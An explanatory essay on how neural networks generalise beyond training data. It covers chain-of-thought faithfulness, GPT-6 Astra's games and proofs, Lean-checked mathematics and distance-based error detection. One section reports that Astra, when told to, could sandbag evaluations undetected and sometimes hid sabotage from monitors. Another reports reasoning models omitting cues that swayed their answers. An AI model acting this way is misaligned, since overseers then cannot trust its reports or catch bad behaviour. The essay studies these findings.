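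The models' errors show that their written steps had little to do with their answers. After training on everything except "rotate twice", the models always wrote the correct intermediate step for it but almost never the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models continued as in the most similar combination they knew, "rotate, then move", which turns ABCD into OPQN. Models trained only on "rotate, then move" and tested on "move, then rotate" always wrote the wrong intermediate step but still gave the right answer, because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result.

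Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

Some of these failures are only weak evidence of the models' limits. In the hardest tests, which the models failed completely, the instructions named an operation that had never appeared in training, so no learner could have known what they meant. The test with three known combinations is fairer, but training on only three does little to make a model learn the operations separately. Large language models train on far more combinations. The models also recovered quickly once the researchers added examples of the new combination, amounting to about 0.015% of the training data, which suggests that they had already learned most of what they needed.

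Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical bound:

average loss in use ≤ average loss in training + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Δ is the distribution shift, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of cases under the two distributions, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

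The bound only weakly supports their conclusion. It limits how bad performance can get after a small shift, but doesn't imply that a large shift must do harm. Once Δ reaches 0.5, it allows any loss up to the maximum. It also uses the loss on the training examples, but the argument requires the loss on held-out data. With no shift and many examples, the formula would imply that any network that fits its training data also does well on new cases, which is false for the image network that memorised shuffled labels.

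### Objections, and a theory of familiar steps

Sean Goedecke writes in a blog post that he doesn't think the study is very good, and notes that it trained a transformer with only about 600,000 parameters (weights). Size alone probably doesn't explain the results, because Zhao and colleagues found similar trends on the artificial tasks when they trained models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch and when they fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The narrow training data seems a more serious limitation, and enlarging the model doesn't remove it.

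Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain how a chain of thought could let a model solve problems outside its training distribution. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* describes a model that solves a new problem by repeating steps that are each in-distribution. In long addition, for example, there are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers (counting those that start with zeros), so nearly every sum is new. But each column contains two digits and perhaps a carried 1, which makes only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A model that has learned these cases can add numbers that weren't in its training data. In the paper's bound, one term for the error from limited data grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps only double that term. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* also treats learning as achievable even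 when the test problems don't overlap with the training problems at all.

The theory requires each step to be familiar to the model. The models of Zhao and colleagues may have failed because the second step wasn't. They still had the whole instruction in their input when they took that step, so an unfamiliar combination could make even a known operation unfamiliar. If so, the experiment and the theory are compatible, and the question is whether a large model has learned to carry out a step regardless of what surrounds it.

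### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designs benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) that people find easy and don't require specialised knowledge. Its ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People have solved all of the games. According to the foundation, the best AI score was 0.50% when it released the benchmark in March 2026.

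OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% under the same conditions, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Both scores are from the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It works the same way for every model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes.

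Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's tools for long conversations and preserves hidden reasoning between moves. With this harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve.

ARC Prize also examined Astra's notes, in which the model tracked the objects in a game, recorded the rules as it discovered them, and developed a shorthand for planning its moves. If the unpublished games stayed out of its training data, it must have worked out these rules by playing. This counts against any version of the direct-fit hypothesis in which a network needs close examples of the particular task. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim by Zhao and colleagues that even moderate distribution shifts make reasoning fragile, unless games like these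 somehow count as nearly in-distribution.

The games may resemble Astra's training data in some respects. Exploring, keeping notes and planning a route are all common in text and program code, and the games share one format, which had been public for six months. ARC Prize doesn't say whether Astra was trained on similar games. The foundation notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. It also says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

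### What counts as close to the training data?

A coded sentence can be close to a language model's training data in one respect and far from it in another. The original sentence may be ordinary or scrambled, the cipher may be common or rare, and the request may be worded in a usual or unusual way. Each letter shift may also be familiar even if the combination isn't. The cipher's frequency strongly affected GPT-4's performance, whereas the theory of familiar steps holds that a model can do a task that is new as a whole if it is familiar with the steps.

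Researchers also can't measure any of these directly when the training data are secret. McCoy and colleagues used two public collections, C4 and the Pile, as stand-ins. Their estimates predicted which three shifts GPT-4 could decode, but not how the three ranked by accuracy. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. The team suggests that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of forum posts and explanatory texts. Web text is an even poorer guide to the training data of reasoning models, because reinforcement learning adds practice problems and the model's own attempts at them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully estimate how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data.

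Calling a task close because a model succeeded and distant because it failed would be circular, since no result could then count against the idea that closeness determines accuracy. McCoy and colleagues mostly avoided this by basing their predictions on how language models are trained and using separate word counts to check how common the tasks were. Their number-sorting test could have contradicted those predictions. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how close the ARC-AGI-3 games are to Astra's training data, so we can't tell from Astra's success whether it extrapolated or interpolated in some space we can't inspect.

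### How a model added 36 and 59

Unlike the other networks, a language model can answer a question about its own method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared such an answer with what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work. They replaced parts of the network with an approximate copy made of "features", internal signals that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and traced how the features influenced one another.

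To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts that don't mention addition. In one, the model had to predict the year of a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature affects the answer. It also suggests that the model has a collection of small memorised facts it can use in many places, which is something between a stored list of sums and a single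 rule for addition.

Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by the "clock" method. Researchers had already fully worked out this method in small networks trained on modular addition.

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This correctly explains why the sum is 95, but as far as the tracing shows, it isn't how the model computed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and having learned to add by a separate process. People usually explain such a sum by carrying the 1, so we would expect a system trained to produce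 likely text to explain it that way too.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the tracing gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The example is also limited to a one-word answer that the model explained afterwards. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, so it might be a better guide to how the model reached its answer.

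### Cues that written reasoning leaves out

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, they ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a cue that favours one option, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C when given the cue, the cue presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

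Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their study, when the cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left the cue out, so detailed reasoning was not a sign of an honest account.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a cue and once with each of the six kinds of cue, for a total of 41,832 answers. The cues influenced 10,276 of the answers given with a cue, or about 29%. Among these influenced answers, the share whose reasoning left out the cue ranged from 10.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 60.3% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash. How developers had trained a model affected this share more than the model's size did.

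These rates are imprecise because they depend on a judgment about what counts as acknowledging a cue. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For cues that appeal to the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. It is therefore unsafe to compare Young's figures directly with those of Chen and colleagues, or to conclude from them that newer models are more honest.

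By a simple keyword count, acknowledgements of the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that models recognise the cue's influence and systematically suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the cue.

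Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that justified biased answers to ordinary questions without mentioning the bias, or used plainly illogical shortcuts to solve problems. Models trained to reason did better but still had the problem.

Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can still help people detect bad behaviour even if it doesn't match the model's internal computation exactly. Readers who can check every step, as a computer does with a formal proof, can also establish that the conclusion follows without knowing how the model found it. The omissions do most harm when the steps are plausible but not conclusive, as in a medical diagnosis, and the reader takes them as the reasons for the answer.

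### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this works less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors.

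Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and says that overall it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the company concludes that it needs ways to check a model's alignment besides reading its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

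Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

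Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest why companies might resist such a standard. It scored 62.7% when it had to carry its ideas forward in visible notes and 99.9% when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning. That harness also condensed long conversations, so preserving the reasoning may account for only part of the difference.

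## Machine-written proofs that a computer checks

A language model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer. This matters much less for a mathematical proof, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who wrote it. If the proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step. In 2026, language models solved several well-known open problems with proofs checked this way. Nobody can fully explain how the models found these proofs, but people can trust the results without knowing that or how close the problems were to the training data.

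### What the kernel checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks each proof against fixed rules. One rule is that a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A together give a proof of B. If any step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof. Other parts of Lean fill in routine steps, but a mistake there can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

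Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

`theorem cube_mod_six : ∀ r : Fin 6, r * r * r = r := by decide`

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and Fin 6 is the set of numbers from 0 to 5, with multiplication that wraps around at 6. The theorem therefore says that cubing a number doesn't change its remainder on division by 6. The word "decide" makes Lean prove this by working through the cases, and the kernel checks the calculation:

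| r | r × r × r | Remainder on division by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 |
| 5 | 125 | 5 |

The proof would fail with 4 in place of 6, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 4.

The kernel checks a proof from a language model in the same way. Unlike accuracy on held-out data, its result applies to a single proof, and it is just as reliable when the theorem is unlike anything in the training data.

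A model could still cheat, because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add an axiom, a statement assumed without proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how a program called Comparator blocks these tricks. Comparator checks the submitted theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, against a trusted copy. It also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Users then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the sealed-off environment in which it runs.

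### Is it the right statement?

The kernel can't determine whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. Someone who didn't know that arithmetic in Fin 6 wraps around would misread the theorem about cubes. Lean also stops subtraction of natural numbers at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and defines division by zero as zero. A statement that looks right can therefore be true in Lean only because of such a convention.

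Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent that worked on questions posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. One question used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, but a person had to decide which version answered Erdős's question.

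A checked proof may not be new, either, since Lean would accept a correct proof from an old paper as readily as a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had actually found existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository. In August OpenAI had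 released ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to Noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have reviewed the whole collection in a day.

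Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in or near his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

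An earlier test shows why the missing proofs matter. In February, a group of mathematicians published First Proof, ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the group's own trials, AI systems confidently gave proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI then submitted its own attempts and believed six were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those six. The models have improved since then, but experts still need to review any proof that a computer hasn't checked.

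### A checked theorem with a different paper

In September OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth outside force can make the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, break down in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean. The proof doesn't cover the version without an outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

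OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared them and found that the arguments differ. In one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorems need five and so prove something weaker. In another, both the bound and the method are different. The researchers say the Lean proof doesn't show that OpenAI's paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

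In a small example of this, they gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean can check only whether the final proof establishes the theorem, so a model that keeps revising until Lean accepts the proof may repair or replace the original argument without any indication that it has done so.

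Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating faithfully from ordinary language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This argument concerns the worst possible texts, so it is weak evidence of how often translations of actual papers go wrong. Their direct comparison of OpenAI's files is better evidence.

In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but people who study the paper are reading a different proof from the one Lean checked. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a valid method, but apparently not the one it had used.

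### How often do models succeed?

OpenAI chose which results to publish, so we can't calculate a success rate from its October release. Adamczewski and Bloom measured one on 68 conjectures, mostly Erdős problems, that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a $300 budget and a 72-hour time limit.

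A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. For two of the five, only one of three attempts succeeded, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The solutions came from different sources with different budgets, so 17 out of 68 is not a success rate for any model.

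A model that succeeds in only 3% of its attempts can still be useful if Lean checks its proofs, although that success rate would make most systems useless. In 100 attempts, Lean would accept three proofs on average and reject the other 97, so the failures would waste money but mislead nobody. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the cost at roughly $10,000 per solution. Without a checker, the model might return 100 confident answers, and someone would have to find the three good ones.

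A model can still fail to find a proof because the problem is unlike its training data. It may also find a correct argument but be unable to formalise it, for instance because Lean's mathematical library lacks a result the proof needs. A low score in Lean can therefore underestimate a model's mathematical ability.

### Proofs that don't explain

The six-row table proves that cubing preserves remainders on division by 6, but it doesn't explain why 6 is special. A second proof uses the fact that n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). The factors are three consecutive whole numbers, so one is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, which makes the product divisible by 6. This argument also suggests new results, such as that the product of four consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 24. Philosophers call proofs like the second one explanatory. Both proofs are valid, and Lean would accept either.

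Mathematicians faced this difference on a much larger scale in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. They showed that a smallest counterexample would contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. No person could check all these cases by hand, so a computer checked that each arrangement could be replaced by a smaller one without making the map four-colourable. This meant that no smallest counterexample could exist.

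The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and see that it holds. He said that accepting Appel and Haken's argument meant relying on evidence that a machine had worked correctly, as in an experiment. He compared this to a community accepting theorems because a genius called Simon says they are true.

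Using a proof assistant partly addresses this objection. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean. People then had to trust only Coq's general-purpose kernel, which they had tested on many other theorems, instead of programs written for this one. They still rely on a machine, but human checking is fallible too. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the same theorem in 1879, and nobody noticed the mistake in it for 11 years.

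Today's language models resemble Simon more than Appel and Haken's computer did, because nobody can fully trace how a language model finds a proof, whereas Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing. But when a kernel checks the proof, nobody has to trust the model.

But checking a proof doesn't help anyone understand it. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston thought the four-colour controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that mathematicians also wanted to understand why it was true. He measured progress by human understanding. He wrote that his own rapid results on foliations, a topic in geometry, had driven others out of the field, and he thought this was partly because he had published theorems without conveying the thinking behind them.

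Several readers have complained that the 2026 proofs are hard to understand. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the paper isn't written for humans, but could help the field after serious rewriting. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the October paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

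Other machine-written proofs have been easier to learn from. One of Astra's results settled a question that Erdős first asked in 1931, about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

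While trying to understand the proof, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski write that none of Astra's five solutions has yet been "properly 'digested'". So the proofs may be poorly understood partly because they are new and some are badly written. The four-colour theorem may be a harder case, since a later proof from 1997 still needed a computer to check 633 arrangements.

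### Questions without a checker

Outsiders can use Lean to check a proof only if the question can be stated in Lean's language and they can obtain the proof. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI claims to have a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, but has not published it. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof, and nobody else can check it until it is public.

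For most medical questions, nobody can write the formal statement to be proved. A theorem that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia would need an exact definition of pneumonia in terms of pixels, and hospitals need trained networks because nobody has one. A laboratory can check a predicted protein structure, but prediction is useful largely because it avoids slow laboratory work. Forecasters can check a forecast accurately against the actual weather, but only after people have had to decide whether to evacuate.

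Some answers are hard to find but fairly easy to test, such as a graph with a given property. Even these tests can be unreliable. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in July 2026 another benchmark removed two problems because the programs that checked their answers could not reliably recognise correct solutions. Everyday questions, such as whether a contract is fair or whether a summary leaves out something important, usually have no agreed test that a program can apply.

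## How closeness to the training data is measured, and how well it predicts errors

For most questions people ask neural networks, no program can check the answer, so users need some other sign that it may be wrong. An obvious one is the input's distance from the training data, which a program can often calculate before anyone knows the right answer. Inputs that a network gets wrong tend to be farther from the training data than those it gets right. But a user who relied on distance would miss many errors and doubt many correct answers, and two reasonable ways of measuring distance can give opposite results.

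### Lymph nodes at two hospitals

In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The inputs were small patches of microscope slides from one Dutch hospital. On slides held back from training, the AUC averaged 0.98 over five training runs. On 34,904 patches from a second Dutch hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently, it averaged 0.94.

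For one of the five networks, they then measured how far each patch from the second hospital lay from the training patches. The network turns a patch into 512 numbers just before its final layer, and these serve as the patch's coordinates in representation space. Pizzochero and Ratti scale the coordinates so that every patch becomes a vector of length 1, find the k nearest training patches, and calculate

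S = average distance to the k nearest training inputs / √2

Two vectors of length 1 at right angles are √2 apart. None of the 512 numbers is negative, so no two patches can be farther apart than that, and S runs from 0 to 1. Suppose all k neighbours lie at an angle of 30 degrees to the new patch. Each is then 2 × sin 15° = 0.52 away, and S = 0.52 / 1.41 = 0.37.

With k = 10, the median score was 0.11 for patches the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. If all the neighbours were at the same angle, these scores would correspond to about 9 and 15 degrees.

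The scores of correct and wrong answers overlap considerably. About one in ten correct answers scored above 0.21, compared with fewer than half of the wrong ones. Suppose the network is right on 880 of 1,000 patches, and a laboratory sends every patch that scores above 0.21 to a pathologist. The pathologist would receive about 88 correct answers and fewer than 60 wrong ones, and more than 60 errors would go unreviewed. The score still has some value, since checking the same number of patches at random would find only about 18 errors.

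Pizzochero and Ratti designed S to answer a philosophical question, not to detect errors. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates the data it was built to fit and predicts data it was not built to fit. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that training selects a network for patterns rather than individual images, so a correct answer on a new image counts as accommodation to the extent that the image shares its patterns with the training images. Because nearly all the correct answers had low scores, they conclude that most successes of machine learning lean towards accommodation.

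The scale makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. For two unrelated patches whose 512 coordinates are the absolute values of random draws from a normal distribution, S would be about 0.60, so a score near 1 is hard to reach even for unrelated inputs. S also hardly changed between hospitals, although the AUC was lower at the second. With k = 1,000, the median S for correct answers was 0.18 on held-out patches from the first hospital and 0.19 on patches from the second.

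They also applied the score to ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They hid 15% of the residues in each of 300 proteins that had entered a database in 2026, years after the model's training data ended, and had the model predict them. For the 5,583 correct answers, the median score was 0.17 with k = 10. This is weak evidence about errors, because they report scores only for correct answers. Each protein also has a single score for all its residues, so the score can't separate right from wrong answers within a protein.

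### Does distance add anything to confidence?

A network already outputs a confidence score, so using it takes no extra computation. Among the correct answers on lymph-node patches, the rank correlation between S and confidence was −0.85 with k = 100. Confidence stayed close to 1 up to an S of about 0.15 and then fell steadily. The two measures therefore put these patches in much the same order, with higher S corresponding to lower confidence. Pizzochero and Ratti did not test whether S catches errors that confidence alone would miss.

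The arrangement of the training patches suggests why distance and confidence agree. In representation space, the patches form two dense arcs, one for each diagnosis, with a gap between them. A patch in the gap is far from the training patches and probably also close to the boundary where the network switches from one diagnosis to the other, so the network's confidence is low.

The network might be very confident about a patch far from both the decision boundary and the training data, even though no similar examples support its answer. To test whether distance from the training data helps predict errors in such cases, researchers could group patches by confidence and check whether the more distant ones in each group are wrong more often.

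### The range of the data

Chemists have dealt with this problem for decades under the name "applicability domain". In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for models that regulators use to estimate a chemical's properties from its structure. One principle requires "a defined domain of applicability", meaning a stated range of chemicals for which the model is meant to be reliable. Another requires a mechanistic interpretation only "if possible". Regulators can therefore accept a model that nobody can explain, as long as its limits are stated.

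The simplest way to define such a domain is to record the lowest and highest value of each property in the training data. This works for a handful of properties but not for hundreds. If the training data contain N chemicals, a new one from the same distribution has a probability of (N − 1) / (N + 1) of falling within the range of any one property. With 1,000 chemicals, that is 99.8%. But for 500 unrelated properties, the probability of falling within every range is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of new chemicals would count as outside the domain even though they came from the training distribution.

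The convex hull of the training points is even smaller than this box of ranges. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2) / d training points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

The hull fails in a similar way for real images, although they don't fill a ball evenly. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with the internal coordinates of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When they used 10 of the 512 coordinates, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 coordinates and 1% with 30. Bonnasse-Gahot found most test inputs inside the hull, but only after a second network had compressed the last hidden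 layer's values into a few coordinates, so the result depends on the space in which researchers draw the hull. When nearly every input lies outside the hull, being outside can't help a user decide which answers to doubt.

### Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

Most current methods measure how far outside an input lies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the training data spread in each direction:

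distance² = smallest value, over the classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the input's position in representation space, μ_c is the average position of the training examples in class c, and Σ describes the spread of the examples around these averages. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides the difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation, then adds up the squares. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A point 3 units from the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 in the first direction, which is unremarkable, but 6 in the second, which would be extremely rare.

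This method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) first scales the vectors to length 1, which encourages the clouds to fit the assumption better, according to *MahaVar* (2026).

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, assume no particular shape for the distribution of the training data. They also scale the vectors to length 1, then measure the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training input and flag the input if this distance exceeds a threshold. A common threshold is the distance that only 1% of the reference inputs exceed. The lymph-node score is similar but averages over the k nearest inputs instead of using only the k-th.

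### Unfamiliar images that networks still classify well

Researchers usually judge these methods by how well they separate one collection of data from another, such as photographs of animals from photographs of textures. But users want to know which answers are wrong, and a system may easily classify an input from another collection correctly.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested the connection on radar images of ten kinds of target. They trained networks on simulated images with heavy random noise added, because the noise helped the networks handle real images. They then used deep nearest neighbours with k = 1 to flag outliers, setting the threshold to flag about 1% of noisy simulated images. The table gives the range over four networks.

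| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The method flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones from similar angles, but the networks classified the clean ones more accurately. For one network, it flagged 92% of the clean images. That network classified 92% of the flagged images correctly, compared with 83% of the unflagged ones. Removing the noise made the images much less like the training data, but accuracy rose by 3 to 5 percentage points for two of the networks and fell by about 3 for the other two, so distance from the training data doesn't indicate whether a change makes the task easier or harder.

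Distance predicted errors better within a single group. Among the real images from similar angles, all four networks did worse on those flagged as outliers. The weakest network got 52% of the flagged images right, compared with 76% of the rest. A large distance was therefore some reason to doubt a network's answer on an individual real image, but comparing the groups by their share of outliers would have been misleading.

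The results for the steeper angle are less certain because there were only 114 images, but the network with the largest share of outliers among them (96%) was also the most accurate on them (81%). Rainey and colleagues conclude that the method is not a good proxy for whether a network can do its task on new data.

### When training hides the difference

Training can also bring unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones in representation space. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, examined 13 versions of a network that classifies skin lesions. The network learned to diagnose lesions from ISIC, a large public collection of lesion images. Its training also included unlabelled images from PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone photographs, and discouraged the network from representing the two collections differently. Such training is meant to stop a network from relying on cues about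 an image's source, as the chest X-ray networks did.

Tran then tested whether distance could separate the smartphone photographs from ISIC test images. Five distance measures, including Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, had average AUCs of 0.40 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The smartphone photographs tended to lie closer to the ISIC training data than the ISIC test images did. In one group of networks, the photographs' median squared Mahalanobis distance was 8.6, compared with 13.5 for the test images.

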